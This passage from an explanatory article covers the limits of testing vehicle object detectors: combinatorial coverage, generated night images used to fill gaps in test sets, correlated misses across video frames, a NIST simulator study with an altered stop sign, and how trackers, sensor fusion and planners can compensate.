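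Pairwise testing is a common shortcut in which every pair of values appears together in at least one test. Brown has to appear at least once with each angle, each light condition and so on. Colours and angles alone form 80 pairs, and each test can include only one of them, so pairwise testing takes at least 80 tests.

| Coverage | Tests | Images at 300 per test |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair of values | at least 80 | at least 24,000 |
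| Every set of three values | at least 480 | at least 144,000 |
| Every combination | 9,600 | 2,880,000 |

Pairwise testing can miss any failure that needs three conditions at once, such as a brown car seen from behind at dusk. Colour, angle and light can combine in 320 ways, and 80 tests cover at most 80 of them, so at least three quarters go untested. A failure that depends on all five factors has less than a 1% chance of being tested. The errors that Boreiko and colleagues found with SCROD often depended on several factors, since changing the colour, angle or size alone could correct them.

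Even a test of all 9,600 combinations covers only the values on the list. The eight angles are 45 degrees apart, and one of SCROD's errors disappeared when the car turned by ten degrees, so the test could miss errors that occur only between the listed angles.

### Finding the conditions a test set lacks

Nobody can test every condition, so it helps to know which missing ones would change the conclusion. Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation*, looked for such gaps in test sets and filled them with generated images. In one example, they built a test set of 1,000 daytime and 100 night street scenes from BDD100K, and compared an object detector trained on daytime images with one trained on both.

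The method uses a vision-language model to label each image as day or night, rain or clear weather and so on. It then checks which labels correspond to differences in how the detector processes images. The detector turns each image into a long list of numbers, and the method sorts these lists into six clusters. If most images with one label land in the same cluster, the detector evidently processes them differently from the rest. Night images had the highest share in a single cluster, at 81%, followed by rain at 50%.

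Finally, an image generator turned the daytime scenes into night scenes with the same objects in the same places. The table shows the mAP of both detectors at an IoU of 0.5.

| Test images | Trained on day | Trained on day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Original set (few night images) | 0.467 | 0.462 |
| With synthetic night images added | 0.403 | 0.417 |
| With real night images added | 0.427 | 0.443 |

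The detector trained only on daytime images scores higher on the original set, but the other detector scores higher on both extended sets. The synthetic images therefore led to the same choice of detector as the real ones. However, the daytime-only detector's lead on the original set is only half a point, and the researchers give no confidence intervals.

The right choice of detector also depends on how often the vehicles will drive at night. On real images, the daytime detector scores 0.9 points higher than the detector trained on both by day, but 5.7 points lower at night. If the overall score were a simple weighted average, the detector trained on both would score higher once night scenes exceeded about 14% of the test set. Night images are 9% of the original set, which would be a fair mix for a fleet that rarely drives after dark. A test set should match the conditions the vehicles will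 meet, and the safety case should also report the result for each condition separately.

To work with car colours, this method would need to analyse individual objects. One small brown car hardly changes the numbers that describe a whole street scene, so the brown cars would not form a cluster. Hashemi and colleagues found that rain and snow were harder to pick out than night, and argue that such subtle conditions are also less likely to affect performance. That may be true of weather, but a car's colour can determine whether the detector finds that car, even when the rest of the image is unaffected. The researchers suggest analysing cut-outs of objects in future, and also leave edits of single objects to later work.

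Their generator also had to learn from real night images in the same dataset, so it couldn't have filled a gap for which no real images existed. When the researchers tried a badly matched generator, their statistical checks showed the mismatch, but the comparison of the detectors on BDD100K hardly changed. Good scores on such checks are therefore not enough to show that a detector will respond to synthetic images as it does to real ones.

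### Why the next frame may not help

The 1% limit on the miss rate after 300 trials without a miss assumes that the trials are independent, but frames from a video are not. Suppose the 300 images show ten cars in 30 frames each. If the detector treats a car the same way in every frame, the test contains only ten independent trials, and ten trials without a miss rule out only miss rates above 26%.

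Assuming that a detector's errors are independent from frame to frame can make it look much safer than it is. If it misses 5% of cars in any one frame and the errors are independent, the chance of ten misses in a row is 0.05¹⁰, about one in ten trillion. At ten frames per second, the vehicle would practically never overlook a car for a whole second. But a car that is hard to detect because of its colour is hard to detect in every frame. Suppose the detector misses 4% of cars in 90% of their frames, and the rest in about 1.5% of theirs. The overall miss rate is still 5%, but the detector now misses about one car in 70 ten times in a row (0.04 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 1.4%).

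The distance to the car changes from frame to frame, so real errors are neither random nor constant. Vassilev and colleagues at NIST, the American measurement institute, measured this with a stop sign in the CARLA simulator. A car approaches the sign at 30 mph while five detectors (YOLOv8, YOLOv9, RT-DETR and two versions of DETR) each output a confidence score. The researchers set scores below 0.20 to zero and then average the five. To pass, the average must reach 0.75 before the car is 25.55 metres from the sign, the stopping distance the researchers use, and must not fall below 0.75 after that.

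The detectors pass easily with an ordinary sign in clear weather. In another clear-weather run, the researchers changed the sign's colour, texture and contrast.

| Distance to the altered sign | Average confidence |
|---|---|
| 43.6 to 34.6 m | about 0.65 |
| 31.6 m | 0.15 |
| 25.6 m (stopping distance) | 0.40 |
| 22.6 m | 0.70 |
| 19.6 m | 0.60 |
| 16.6 m | 0.42 |
| about 8 m | high and stable |

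The car goes from 34.6 to 31.6 metres from the sign in less than a quarter of a second, as the average confidence falls from about 0.65 to 0.15. The five detectors also agree closely at 31.6 metres, so almost all of them no longer detect the sign, and running several camera detectors side by side would not have helped there. Vassilev and colleagues treat close agreement on a low confidence as an indication of systemic failure.

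This result comes from a single altered sign, and the researchers changed its colour, texture and contrast together, so the effect of colour alone is unknown. The average confidence is also hard to interpret. A value of 0.40 could mean that two detectors reported a confidence of 1 and three detected nothing, or that all five reported confidences near 0.40. Applying the same threshold of 0.75 to DETR and the YOLO models isn't equally strict for each, because their confidences aren't comparable.

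The researchers also drove a real car towards a stop sign with a person standing partly in front of it. At 10 mph, the average confidence fell from about 0.85 to 0.15 at ten metres and recovered by about seven metres, just before the stopping distance of six metres. At 25 mph, all five detectors missed the sign until the car was closer to it than the stopping distance of about 19 metres. These drives show that such lapses also occur outside a simulator, but they don't test changes to the sign's appearance, because the sign was only partly hidden.

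The study used four levels of obstruction and three values for each of five weather settings, which made 972 scenarios. The researchers say that testing every combination kept them from including more factors. They suggest instead using random sampling or a search that starts from the scenarios with the worst results.

### What the rest of the vehicle can do

A manufacturer can fairly reply that the vehicle doesn't brake based on one detector's output in a single frame, but each of the systems the vehicle relies on has its own limits.

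A tracker can bridge a short gap in detection. It might have helped with the altered stop sign, because the sign doesn't move and the detectors reported it with moderate confidence before they lost it. But a tracker can't follow an object that the detector has never found. Many trackers also require several detections before they treat an object as real, so that a stray false positive doesn't make the car brake. If a tracker needs three detections in a row and the detector misses a brown car in 90% of frames, the chance of detecting the car in all of any three given frames is only 0.1%. In the *PaniCar* tests, three trackers failed to bridge the gaps that flashing lights caused.

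Sensor fusion is a stronger reply because radar and lidar don't depend on a car's visible colour. The safety case still needs to include how often all the sensors miss the same brown car. This rate can be several times the product of their separate miss rates, as in the earlier example of black cars at night. Stationary cars are particularly difficult because many driver-assistance systems have discounted radar echoes from stationary objects to avoid braking for bridges and signs.

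The planner, which decides how the vehicle drives, can make some errors harmless. If it brakes for anything solid in the vehicle's path, it doesn't matter if the detector mistakes a yellow car for a bus. It can also slow the vehicle where detection is uncertain. In the earlier example, a brown car first detected at 15 metres led to a collision at 45 km/h. At 30 km/h, the stopping distance on a dry road is 13.1 metres, so the vehicle would stop in time.

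Unstable detection can also disrupt the planner. Vassilev and colleagues warn that a sudden drop in the detector's confidence could lead the planner to cancel braking it has already begun. The planner could instead keep braking until another sensor confirms that the road is clear, but the car would then stop more often for objects that aren't there.

To rely on any of these replies, the manufacturer has to test the whole vehicle with brown cars. It could drive the vehicle on a track towards the same stationary target, covered in silver or brown film, at dusk and in daylight, and record when the camera, tracker and brakes each respond. If the camera detects the brown target ten metres later than the silver one but the vehicle stops at the same point, the other systems have made up for the delay in those conditions. If the vehicle stops later or hits the target, the colour has affected braking,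 and the manufacturer has to reduce the effect or justify the remaining risk.
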